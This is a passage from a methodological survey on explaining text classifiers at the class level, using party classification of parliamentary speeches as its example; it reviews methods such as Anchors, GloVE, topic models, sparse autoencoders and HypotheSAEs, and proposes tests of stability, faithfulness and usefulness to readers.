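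Exact phrases, like word pairs, are often too rare to describe a party. Most methods therefore use units that can match different wordings, such as sets of words, topics or short descriptions.

### Rules that fix a prediction

The anchors that Mor and colleagues counted were single words. In the original Anchors method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, an anchor can be several words from one text that together fix the label. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant review that praises the menu and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". The anchor for its positive label is the set "great", "not", "bad" and "fine".

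Two numbers describe an anchor. *Precision* is the probability that the classifier keeps its label when the anchor words stay and other words change at random:

Prec(A) = P( f(x) = f(t) )

where t is the original text, f(t) is its label and x is a random altered copy that still contains the anchor A. *Coverage* is the share of texts in the collection that contain all the anchor words. In the example, precision is 0.97 and coverage is 0.12.

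Ideally, the search would find the anchor with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. Coverage is slow to compute and requires a collection of texts, so the standard software looks for the shortest anchor instead. To estimate precision, it makes many copies of the text and independently gives each word outside the anchor a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder.

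An anchor can show that the classifier relies on "not" and "bad" together to classify a review as positive, which separate word scores cannot show. But the anchor's precision is measured only on altered copies of the same text. A review that says "the food was not great, the wine was bad and the music was fine" contains both words and is hardly positive. Before using an anchor to describe a party, a researcher should find the real speeches that contain it and count how many the classifier assigns to that party.

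Lopardo and colleagues prove that a version of the method that checks every possible anchor never selects a word that has no effect on the classifier's output. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, this version selects the words with the largest positive weights once each weight is multiplied by a measure of the word's rarity. It can also leave out an important word because the text repeats it too often.

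For example, suppose a classifier assigns a speech to party A only if it contains both "cut" and "taxes". A speaker says "cut" once and "taxes" five times. The chance that all five copies of "taxes" disappear is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so "cut" alone has a precision of 97%. The search can stop there, which leaves "taxes", the speaker's main subject, out of the explanation.

In a long speech, many words may each contribute a little to the label. Only a long anchor will then keep the label from changing, and few other speeches will contain all of its words.

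### Merging rules and concepts

One way to turn explanations of single speeches into a description of a party is to merge similar rules. GLocalX (Setzu et al., 2021) does this for tables of data. It starts with a rule for each prediction, such as "if income is below 20,000 and debt is above 5,000, reject the loan". It then repeatedly combines the most similar sets of rules, widening rules that agree and narrowing rules that conflict, as long as the gain in simplicity justifies any loss of accuracy. This works for incomes because 20,000 and 25,000 lie on the same scale, but phrases such as "cut taxes" and "lower taxes" have no such scale, so a program has to detect that they mean nearly the same thing.

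Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use language models for that step. They explain a language model that acts as a judge, deciding whether a text is harmful. Their method, GloVE, works as follows:

1. A second language model proposes short concepts for and against the judge's decision on one text.
2. LIME finds the words that moved the judge towards each label.
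3. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and the program drops concepts without support.
4. The program groups similar concepts from different texts, and a language model suggests common names for each group.
5. A separate check keeps the name that follows from the largest number of concepts in the group, and the merging continues.

In one example, the judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation is that it did so *because* of the cutting and the distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context. The final rules keep this *because*/*despite* form, so they can show exceptions that a word list would leave out.

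The researchers tested the rules on seven collections of texts. The rules reproduced 71% to 98% of the decisions of one judge, Granite Guardian, and did at least as well as an older word-based method. They reproduced 57% to 97% of LlamaGuard's decisions. The older method agreed with LlamaGuard more often on five of the seven collections, but its F1 scores on two of those were very low. High agreement is easy to reach on a collection such as SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of harmful prompts, because a rule that always answered "harmful" would do well.

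In some cases, removing the check on group names sharply reduced agreement with Granite Guardian, from 88% to 5% on one collection and from 99% to zero on another. But even faithful rules may not help people much. Eighteen people each used one of the two sets of rules to predict a judge's answers to ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with the word-based rules, which was not a significant difference.

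GloVE would have a more basic weakness on party speeches, because it checks whether a concept fits the influential words but doesn't alter the text to see whether the concept matters to the classifier. The word "immigration" could support both "welcomes refugees" and "wants stricter borders". A word like "also" supports no concept, so the rules would omit most of the general vocabulary that dominated the explanations of Swedish speeches.

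### Topics as separate reasons

A classifier may assign speeches to the same party for different reasons, and a single ranked list of words mixes those reasons, as with "farm" and "rent" in the earlier example. A topic model could separate them.

A *topic model* treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that each word was produced by drawing a topic according to the document's own topic proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. The software uses the observed words to infer the topics that could have produced them.

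*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) uses LDA to explain classifiers. It turns each input into an artificial document whose "words" are the input's feature values and the label the classifier gave it. The more typical a value is of the label, the more often the document repeats it, and the label is repeated the maximum number of times. After fitting the topics, it explains a class with every topic in which the class's label has more than a minimum probability. For a lender's model, one topic might combine rejection with low income and high debt, and another might combine it with unstable employment.

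In simulated data with known patterns, the average similarity between the patterns and the topics ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The topics tended to contain the right features along with some unnecessary ones. On real data, Georgara and colleagues counted how many of the features that SHAP rated as influential were missing from the topics. They report that fewer than three were missing in most cases on every dataset, but their figures for lung cancer show at least four missing in about two thirds of cases. SHAP is an imperfect standard, so a missing feature is not necessarily an error, but the two methods gave different explanations.

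All these tests used tables with at most 15 features, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would be much harder. ProToMEx's topics could also include words that the classifier ignores. If a program generated inputs with independent features, a link between a feature and a label could come only from the classifier. Speeches generated this way would be nonsense, so a researcher would have to use real ones, where words occur together. Suppose the classifier recognises party A's ministers by the word "we", and they mostly talk about budgets. The topic for party A would then be full of budget words, even if the classifier ignored them.

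### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A topic model starts from words, but a neural network represents a speech as a vector of several hundred numbers. Each number is hard to interpret because it often depends on several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that converts the vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text.

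*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the original vector, h is the list of features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. The function σ typically turns negative numbers into zeros. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers fixed by training, which minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first part is the error in rebuilding the vector, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the features, weighted by λ. Another version keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Because only a few features can describe each text, the most useful ones represent things that recur in many texts, such as illegal immigration or requests for a vote.

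Nobody chooses the features in advance, and they have no names, so a person or a language model has to read the texts in which a feature is strongest and work out what they have in common. The features also depend on the settings. With a larger number of features, for example, one for prices may split into one for high prices and one for low prices. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so it is worth training several before publishing a list.

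Researchers can explain a classifier by training a sparse autoencoder on its internal vectors. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) does this for a version of BERT that sorts news articles into four subjects. The autoencoder turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. One feature responds to sports statistics.

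Their software, SAEfarer, looks at the texts that activate each feature and ranks features by the share of those texts that the classifier assigns to a given class. It can also rank features by a particular kind of error. A researcher using the Austrian classifier could look for features active in Social Democratic speeches that the classifier assigned to a right-wing party, and check whether those speeches are about immigration.

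This ranking needs a minimum number of speeches per feature, as does an average over the speeches that contain a word, because a feature active in only one speech can score 100%. A high rank also shows only that the feature and the label occur together. A stronger test would remove the feature's contribution from the vector and run the rest of the classifier on the result.

In a pilot study, five doctoral students found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features. Pasting a highlighted passage into the software did not always activate the feature again, because the original activation had also depended on the rest of the text.

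### Sentences that describe two parties' speeches

Sentences are the most readable alternative to word lists. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) trace the approach to work by Zhong and colleagues from 2022 and 2023. Zhong and colleagues trained a model to find the texts that best distinguished two collections, showed a sample to a language model and asked it to describe the differences. They kept the descriptions that separated the collections best. In 2024, they switched to statistical models that select predictive features from all the texts, and a language model then describes those features.

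*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that also selects features before describing them. It converts every text into a vector with a general-purpose language model and trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. A regression with a penalty on absolute weights then picks a fixed number of the autoencoder's features that predict the label. For each selected feature, a language model compares ten texts in which the feature is strong with ten in which it is weak, and writes three candidate sentences describing the difference. The program keeps the sentence that best separates further strong examples from weak ones.

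A sentence is useful only if it predicts the label about as well as the feature it describes. Movva and colleagues measure this with a *separation score*. For US parties, it is the share of Republican speeches among those that fit the sentence, minus the share among those that do not. They prove that the size of the score for the sentence can differ from that for the feature by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(feature inactive), P(sentence false))

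Here precision is how often the feature is active when the sentence is true, and recall is how often the sentence is true when the feature is active. If both are 0.85, and the feature and the sentence each apply to 5% of speeches, δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. If the feature's separation were 0.44, the sentence's separation would then be at least 0.28.

They tested the method on speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. They divided the speeches into ten-sentence passages and used about 114,000 for training, 16,000 for choosing settings and 12,000 for the final test. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 32 active per passage, and the method produced 20 sentences. A language model then marked which of the unseen passages fitted each sentence.

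Fifteen of the 20 sentences significantly predicted party when the researchers tested them together, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. The full set reached an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the probability that a random Republican passage scores higher than a random Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A topic-based approach produced ten significant sentences, the 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues produced eight, and a method that directly asks a language model for differences produced five. The last two methods had smaller training samples because of their cost.

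These are some of the significant sentences, in shortened form:

| What the passage does | Difference in Republican share |
|---|---|
| Asks for unanimous consent | +30 points |
| Mentions Senate committee hearings | +18 points |
| Discusses illegal immigration | +15 points |
| Discusses economic growth | +1 point |
| Criticises government policies or actions | −29 points |
| Mentions the national debt or debt limit | −40 points |
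| Criticises tax advantages for the wealthy | −44 points |
| Criticises the handling of the Iraq war | −45 points |

The sentences add information that the phrases lack. A regression on 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study had an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant sentences from a larger run raised it to 0.74. The sentences are also clearer than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but the corresponding sentence shows that the speakers were criticising those companies.

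But much of the list describes power in Congress rather than ideology. Republicans held the presidency and a majority in both chambers, so they ran the daily business and Democrats criticised the government. Hirst and colleagues found the same confound in Canada, and here it appears in full sentences. Movva and colleagues kept passages from the same speech together but do not mention separating speakers, so some sentences may reflect the habits of particular members. With 12,000 test passages, even a one-point difference can be statistically significant once the regression accounts for the other sentences.

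### Explaining a classifier or describing texts

HypotheSAEs did not explain a party classifier in this experiment, because no party classifier was involved. It described differences between speeches whose party was already known. Kerrigan and colleagues draw this contrast between the two uses of sparse autoencoders. The methods take very different things from a classifier:

| Method | Unit | What it uses from the classifier |
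|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Set of words | Its labels for many altered copies of a text |
| GloVE | Concepts with exceptions | Its labels and LIME's word scores |
| ProToMEx | Topics | Its labels |
| SAEfarer | Learned features | Its internal vectors and labels |
| HypotheSAEs and the work of Zhong and colleagues | Sentences | Nothing |

A particular classifier may ignore a pattern that a sentence correctly describes in a party's speeches, or rely on a habit that no sentence mentions. Researchers could apply HypotheSAEs to the classifier's predictions by replacing each speech's real party with the predicted one. The sentences would then describe the speeches the classifier assigns to each party, and comparing them with sentences for the real parties could expose its mistakes. They would still show only what correlates with the predictions, which may differ from what the classifier relies on.

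### Controlling for the kind of speech

Xu and colleagues adapted HypotheSAEs to reduce the influence of confounds. They cite an older finding that talk about national parks predicts party in Congress because public land is unevenly distributed across states, although the subject itself is not especially partisan. Their remedy is to compare speeches only within groups, such as policy speeches and procedural speeches. For feature j in speech i, they calculate

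z′ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − (average of feature j in the speech's group)

y′ᵢ = yᵢ − (average of the party label in the speech's group)

where zᵢⱼ is the strength of the feature and yᵢ is 1 for one party and 0 for the other. They then look for features that predict y′ from z′, giving speeches in small groups more weight. If Republicans give most of the procedural speeches, a feature no longer gains an advantage merely by marking a speech as procedural.

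This fails when a difference changes direction between groups, as "we" did in Canada when the government changed. The effects cancel, as they do when one averages signed word scores. To handle such cases, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different effect in each group. They tested this on artificial collections of bill summaries in which the differences between two sides reversed in 2011. The similarity between the sentences and the true differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Subtracting group averages did not help there, but it worked much better than the original method when the relevant subjects were merely rare.

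On the same congressional speeches that Movva and colleagues used, the correction had little effect. Eight of the ten sentences matched those from the uncorrected method, and three of these eight were still procedural. The two new sentences concerned border security and good economic news. Two scholars rated their usefulness at 3.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for the two sentences they replaced, but there were too few sentences and raters to establish an improvement.

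No correction could have separated party from power in these data, because the Republicans were in the majority throughout.

### When a language model writes a stereotype

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of political parties, so a model can write a convincing sentence about the Social Democrats without using any of their speeches. The sentence may be a *stereotype*, something people commonly say about the party whether or not its members speak that way. Word lists do not have this problem in the same form, because every word on them comes from a speech.

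The risk is greatest if the prompt names the parties and asks how they differ. HypotheSAEs reduces it by showing the language model strong and weak examples of a feature instead of examples from each party. But the prompt can still steer the answer. Xu and colleagues' prompt for Congress gave "mentions that the economy is strong" as an example of a possible feature, and one of their two new sentences was about using statistics to argue that the economy is strong. The pattern may be real, since the feature came from the speeches, but the example could have influenced the wording.

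The best safeguard is to test each sentence on speeches that were not used to write it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also argues for generating many hypotheses and testing them formally. In Movva and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 sentences from direct prompting failed the test. The five that passed linked Republicans with national security and immigration enforcement, and Democrats with healthcare and civil rights. Anyone who follows US politics could have written these without reading a speech. A test on unseen speeches can therefore reject false stereotypes but not true ones. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured stereotyping directly.

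The test has a weak point of its own, because a language model also decides which speeches fit each sentence. If it recognises a speaker as a Democrat, it may be too ready to find criticism of the wealthy. A careful test would:

- use speeches by new members, with names masked;
- ask the language model to quote the passage that fits the sentence;
- have people check a sample without knowing the party;
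- report how large each difference is, not just whether it is significant.

It would also help to have a language model write 20 sentences from the parties' names alone and test them on the same speeches. If these sentences predict a speaker's party as well as those from the full method, the method has added little to what people already say about the parties.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge a series of negative results on sparse autoencoders but argue that these models are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if less effective for acting on known ones. This supports using them to suggest descriptions that nobody would have thought to test. To find out whether a classifier relies on what one of those descriptions says, a researcher still has to rewrite the passages that fit it and see whether the predicted party changes.

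## Testing whether a class-level explanation is reliable

A class word list can change when someone retrains the classifier, omit the words the classifier relies on, or give readers a wrong idea of how it works. Each fault needs its own test, because a list can pass one and fail another.

### Words that disappear after retraining

With their retraining method, Stable Attribution Class Explanation (SACX), Rönnqvist and colleagues measured how much a class word list depends on chance. They tried it on 38,760 English web texts of eight types, including narratives such as news, opinion, how-to guides, song lyrics and transcribed speech. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. They repeated these steps 100 times:

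1. Assign a random two thirds of the texts to training and the rest to validation, then train a classifier whose final layer starts from new random values.
2. Score the words of the correctly labelled validation texts with integrated gradients, and rescale the scores so that their squares add up to one in every text. A word that consists of several tokens gets the score of its highest-scoring token.
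3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words of each text.

They then averaged each word's scores and dropped words selected in fewer than 70% of the runs or found in fewer than five texts.

Without this filter, the lists were almost useless. The top ten words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", with average scores between 0.79 and 0.93. Nine of the ten were selected in only one run each, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The highest-ranked word to pass the filter was "abstract", which 98% of the runs selected. It ranked only 45th, with a score of 0.56. To find 100 stable words for a text type, the researchers had to search down to rank 22,940 on average. No word passed for transcribed speech, on which the classifiers had a mean F1 score of only 26%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

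Rare words cause part of this instability. This kind of average favours them, as it did the village name earlier, but they are less likely to recur across runs. A word found in one text is in the validation set in only about a third of the runs, so it can hardly reach 70% even if every classifier relies on it. For a word found in three texts, the chance that at least one of them is in the validation set is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Counting only the runs in which a word could have been selected would separate the effect of rarity from disagreement between classifiers.

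The threshold matters too. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, set it at 60%, so "lollies", at 66%, counted as a stable word for narratives. Even with 100 runs, the margin of error for such a frequency is about nine percentage points. With ten runs it is nearly 30 points, so ten runs can reveal a word that depends on one lucky run but can't distinguish 60% from 80%.

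Rönnqvist and colleagues also trained linear support-vector machines on the same random splits. The top 100 stable words had an average selection frequency of 92% for the linear models and 74% for XLM-R. The linear models were only slightly less accurate, with an F1 score of 65% against 68%. However, the selection rules differed. A word counted as selected for a linear model if it was among the 1,000 best for its class, and the linear models ignored words found in fewer than about 13 training texts. Both rules favour stability in the linear models, so the gap in selection frequency is not due to the classifiers alone.

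The stability of learned features may depend on what they describe. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 classified sparse-autoencoder features as stable or unstable from their written descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy after 100 labelled examples. The descriptions of stable features tended to concern how words function in sentences, or broad categories of meaning. If this also holds for parliamentary speech, the features that reappear after retraining may describe style more often than policy.

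### Distinctiveness and coverage

A list can be stable and still describe few texts, or describe every class equally well. Rönnqvist and colleagues propose three measures to detect this. *Intrinsic distinctiveness* is the share of a class's words that appear on no other class's list, averaged over the classes:

Dist_int = (1/|C|) Σ_c |K_c \ K_other| / |K_c|

where C is the set of classes, K_c is the word list of class c and K_other contains the words on all the other lists. If 20 of a party's 100 words also appear on another party's list, its share is 0.8. The measure is of little use with two parties when a method sorts words by sign, because the lists then hardly overlap whatever their quality.

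*Coverage* is the average share of a class's list that occurs in one of its texts:

Cov = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/|T_c|) Σ_t |K_c ∩ t| / |K_c|

where T_c is the set of texts in class c and t is one of those texts. Applying the same formula to texts outside the class gives the cross-coverage XCov. *Extrinsic distinctiveness* compares the two:

Dist_ext = (Cov − XCov) / Cov

A list of common function words has high coverage but an extrinsic distinctiveness near zero. A list of village names has the opposite problem.

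Rönnqvist and colleagues compared SACX with the linear models and with a plain TF-IDF ranking, which involves no classifier at all:

| List | Intrinsic distinctiveness | Extrinsic distinctiveness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.6% | 44.3% | 10.1% |
| Linear models | 91.4% | 39.9% | 10.5% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 43.9% | 10.4% |

With SACX, a text contained about ten of the 100 words for its own type and between five and six of those for another type. SACX's small lead in extrinsic distinctiveness is weak evidence in its favour, because the researchers chose several of its settings using these same measures. Other settings raised extrinsic distinctiveness to 59% but sharply reduced coverage.

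The TF-IDF result shows that these measures do not test faithfulness. They only count words in texts, so a list made without a classifier did about as well as SACX on two of the three. The measures are still worth reporting, preferably for speeches that were not used to make the list.

Rönnqvist and colleagues also treat a low share of function words as a sign of quality. The share was 12% for SACX and 16% for the other two methods. This criterion follows a convention in linguistics, but if the classifier relies on function words, it measures how plausible the explanation seems rather than how accurately it describes the classifier.

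### What a stable list can still get wrong

Classifiers can learn the same confound in every run. In 91% of the runs, "lyricsmode", apparently the name of a lyrics website, counted as evidence for song lyrics. Four days of the week were among the top 15 words for opinion, possibly because blog posts carry dates. The classifiers may have relied on these words, but the words reflect the collection of texts more than they reflect opinion or lyrics. Random splits cannot remove such confounds, because both parts of the data contain them.

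For parliamentary speech, it is better to split members, rather than speeches, at random between training and test sets in each run. The classifier then never scores a speech by someone it trained on, so a member's catchphrase can reach the list only if colleagues also use it. This would have been a good test of the Finnish Green cues that came from Erkki Pulliainen. But splitting by member does not remove the effect of government and opposition roles.

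A stable list can also be unfaithful, because the scoring method can make the same error in every run. Zafar and colleagues tested for this by comparing a trained classifier with one whose final layers still had random values. A faithful method should score tokens very differently for the two, since the second classifier has learned nothing about the classes. SHAP's scores did differ, with an overlap of 0.29 between the top-scoring quarters of tokens, compared with 0.65 for two trained classifiers. For integrated gradients, the figures were 0.50 and 0.56, so many tokens ranked high whether or not the final layers were trained.

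Zafar and colleagues used the length of the score vector, whereas SACX adds up signed scores, so their result may not apply to SACX. A researcher can easily check by making a second list from an untrained classifier. Words on both lists may be there because of the scoring method or the underlying general language model.

### Planting a known cue

Nobody knows in advance which words a party classifier relies on, so there is no answer key for its word list. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by adding artificial cues to the training data. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens and set the label according to those tokens. This made each collection 20% larger. The cue took one of three forms:

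- a single token that determined the label;
- a token that determined the label only if a second token was also present;
- two tokens whose order determined the label.

For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned to treat any text with an invented token as a special case.

Two checks confirmed that the classifier had learned the cue. It labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the cue correctly, while a classifier trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The invented tokens therefore had to be the most important ones, and a faithful method should rank them first. The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, counting one top token for the first cue and two for the others. These are the ranges for BERT across the three collections:

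| Scoring method | Single token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The simplest method did best. It scores a word by the length of its gradient vector at the text itself, an approach that integrated gradients was designed to improve on. This length does not show which party the word favours.

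The ranking depended on the model. For an LSTM, the older type of network, the length of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token cues, and integrated gradients usually did better. Small technical choices also had large effects. Bastings and colleagues attribute another study's low success rate in finding planted single tokens, only 12% to 13%, to unsuitable settings. Their own results come from one training run per classifier, so they don't show how much precision varies by chance.

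Some of the instability in SACX's explanations may come from poor scoring rather than from differences between the classifiers, because SACX uses integrated gradients with a placeholder token as the baseline. However, these findings may not fully apply to SACX, which was used with XLM-R rather than BERT and on web texts without planted cues.

A single word that determines the label is also much easier to find than the evidence in a typical speech. A more realistic test for parties would plant several invented words of different strengths. One might occur in 5% of party A's training speeches and 1% of party B's, another in 3% and 2%, and a third only in the speeches of one member who speaks often. After checking that the classifier responds to each word, the researcher would build the class-level word list and see which of them appear on it. This tests the aggregation as well as the scores,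 and shows how weak a cue can be before it drops off the list.

Explanations can also be tested without invented words, by mixing sentences from two known sources. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, combined random sentences by people and by ChatGPT into new documents. If a detector labelled such a document as machine-written, the highest-scoring word should have come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. This was true of 69% of SHAP's top words and 55% of LIME's, compared with 57% for random scores. The same test could use sentences from two parties' speeches. A perfect score would be unlikely, because many sentences in a speech contain no evidence for the speaker's party.

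Planting a cue shows whether a method can find a known shortcut, but not whether the shortcuts it reports in real data exist. To check this, *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in a trained classifier and then tests them on counterfactual texts, which a language model writes to differ in the suspected feature. Its published materials include annotations from an audit of these texts, which is important because a language model asked to remove one phrase may change other things too.

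### Why deleting words can mislead

The most common tests of faithfulness delete words and measure the change in the classifier's output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the two standard formulas:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

where f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for text x. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 without the top words and to 0.85 with only the top words, the scores are 0.40 and 0.05.

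Deletion also damages the sentence. Removing "cut" and "taxes" from "we will cut taxes for small firms" leaves "we will for small firms", which is unlike anything in the parliamentary record. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) explains that the model's output may change because the text is unfamiliar, not because the missing words were important. Sufficiency is the more doubtful measure for a long speech, because the classifier receives ten isolated words instead of several hundred words of prose.

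Schoenegger and colleagues masked ten tokens in texts of 50 to 150 words that detectors of machine-written text had labelled correctly. Accuracy fell by 50 percentage points when the tokens were chosen using SHAP, 47 using LIME and 51 at random. The researchers had noticed that replacing words at random made texts look more human to the detectors, probably because the texts became less coherent. If about half the texts were machine-written, relabelling all of those as human would account for the whole drop, and the test would have measured the damage caused by masking rather than the importance of the words.

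Broken grammar is less useful as a clue for a party classifier, but it might not affect every party equally. Damaged text could look more like speech from the party whose members interrupt themselves more often.

One proposed remedy is to delete the important words from all the texts, retrain the classifier so that it has seen damaged texts in training, and measure how much accuracy drops. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that this no longer tests the original classifier. The test also can't distinguish a wrong explanation from redundant data. If members also say "lower taxes", removing "tax cuts" from every speech may barely change accuracy, even though the original classifier relied on that phrase.

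A simpler precaution is to delete comparison words of similar frequency and grammatical type from the same speeches. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 without the listed words and to 0.65 without the comparison words, 0.15 of the 0.40 drop is specific to the list. Replacing words is better than deleting them where the sentence stays natural. A researcher might replace "tax cuts" with "road repairs", or a catchphrase with a synonym, and have someone read a sample of the results. The deletion test for whole word lists described earlier needs the same precautions.

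### Whether readers can predict the classifier

A faithful list may still not help its readers. In the usual test, people predict the classifier's label for new texts, including texts it gets wrong, and researchers compare the predictions of people who have seen an explanation with those of people who haven't.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with 173 people and classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The task resembles party classification because people do little better than chance at it, while BERT reached 90% accuracy and logistic regression 88%. Participants practised on 20 reviews with explanations, then were tested on ten without them. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the label changed, without altering the experience it described.

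One group received class word lists made in a different way from those described so far. The researchers collected about 13,700 more reviews, labelled them with BERT and trained a linear model to imitate BERT's labels. It matched BERT on 88% of these reviews. The lists contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, and the model's weights also determined which words to highlight in each practice review. Here are the results for BERT:

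| Shown during practice | Guessed BERT's label correctly | Changed BERT's label in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear imitator | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly helped people predict the label, though with about 25 people per group the study could have missed an improvement of around five points. The word lists did help people change the label, and about one edit in five used a listed word.

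Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without understanding how the classifier combines them. A reader might know that two words count for one class and three for another but not which class the classifier will choose. Even the exact weights of logistic regression, which are a completely faithful explanation, raised correct guesses only from 53.1% to 54.5%. Readers' poor predictions therefore don't show that a word list is unfaithful. Editing is a fairer test because a list is meant to identify words that change the output, not to predict every label.

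The result also supports training a simpler model to imitate the classifier as an alternative to combining word scores. A researcher could label a large set of unseen speeches with the party classifier, train logistic regression on those labels and publish its weights, along with how often the two models agree. The regression would still divide weight arbitrarily among correlated words, and it could not represent interactions between words.

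Earlier studies also found that explanations improved people's predictions little or not at all. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses and found that none of five methods clearly improved predictions about text across two kinds of test. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), people studied 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted the labels of 20 new ones, but the explanations did not clearly improve their predictions.

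*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found the opposite. People predicted a classifier's labels at least 12.9% more accurately with explanations than without. But they saw the explanation for the same text they were judging, and highlighted words can reveal the label. A reader who sees insults marked in red can guess "hate speech" without learning anything that applies to the next text. A test of a class word list therefore needs new speeches without highlights.

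Replacing the participants with software makes the test cheaper. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a second model to predict the classifier's answers, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy as the score. This method is useful for comparing many lists, but a model can use patterns that a person would never notice.

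### Why expert approval is weak evidence

Political scientists often validate a word list by asking specialists whether it fits the party. This tests whether the list is plausible, but a plausible explanation can make people's understanding worse. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, 36 students with a background in computer science predicted the detectors' labels before and after seeing explanations. They rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but accuracy fell from 74% to 64% among those who saw its explanations. SHAP received lower ratings, and its users' accuracy rose from 76% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that LIME users may have done worse partly because it displays only ten words. A short list may therefore leave out too much even if people like it.

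Specialists can also reject words that the classifier actually uses. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studies such cases in product reviews. "Problems" sounds negative, but it could be a sign of satisfaction if buyers often write that they had no problems. Researchers can keep such a word and test possible explanations for it, as *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) does. A language model proposes a pattern of language use that could explain why the word is predictive, and the researchers test whether that pattern predicts the label, including in other data.

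Expert judgement is more informative when experts make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Specialists could predict the classifier's label for unseen speeches, with only half of the specialists given the word list first, to see whether it helps. The speeches should include many that the classifier mislabels, because otherwise an expert could match an accurate classifier most of the time just by recognising the party. Once other tests have shown that a surprising word matters to the classifier, keyword-in-context extracts can help the experts work out why.

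### A minimum set of tests

Planting cues comes first because it can rule out a scoring method before anyone spends time on retraining. The tests with people come last because there is no point in showing them a word list that changes from run to run.

| Test | What failure means |
|---|---|
| Plant invented words of different strengths and look for them on the list | The method misses cues of that strength, so a word's absence from the list does not show that the classifier ignores it |
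| Make the same list from an untrained classifier | Words on both lists may reflect the scoring method or the underlying language model |
| Retrain at least ten times with different members in the training data | The list describes one classifier or a few members, and a party with no recurring words should have no list |
| Measure coverage and distinctiveness on unseen speeches | The list applies to few speeches or fits other parties equally well |
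| Replace listed words in unseen speeches, and do the same with comparison words | The classifier does not depend on the listed words, or other words in the speech carry the same information |
| Ask readers to predict labels and edit speeches, with and without the list | The list may be faithful, but it does not help readers anticipate or change what the classifier does |

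## Drawing conclusions about the party itself

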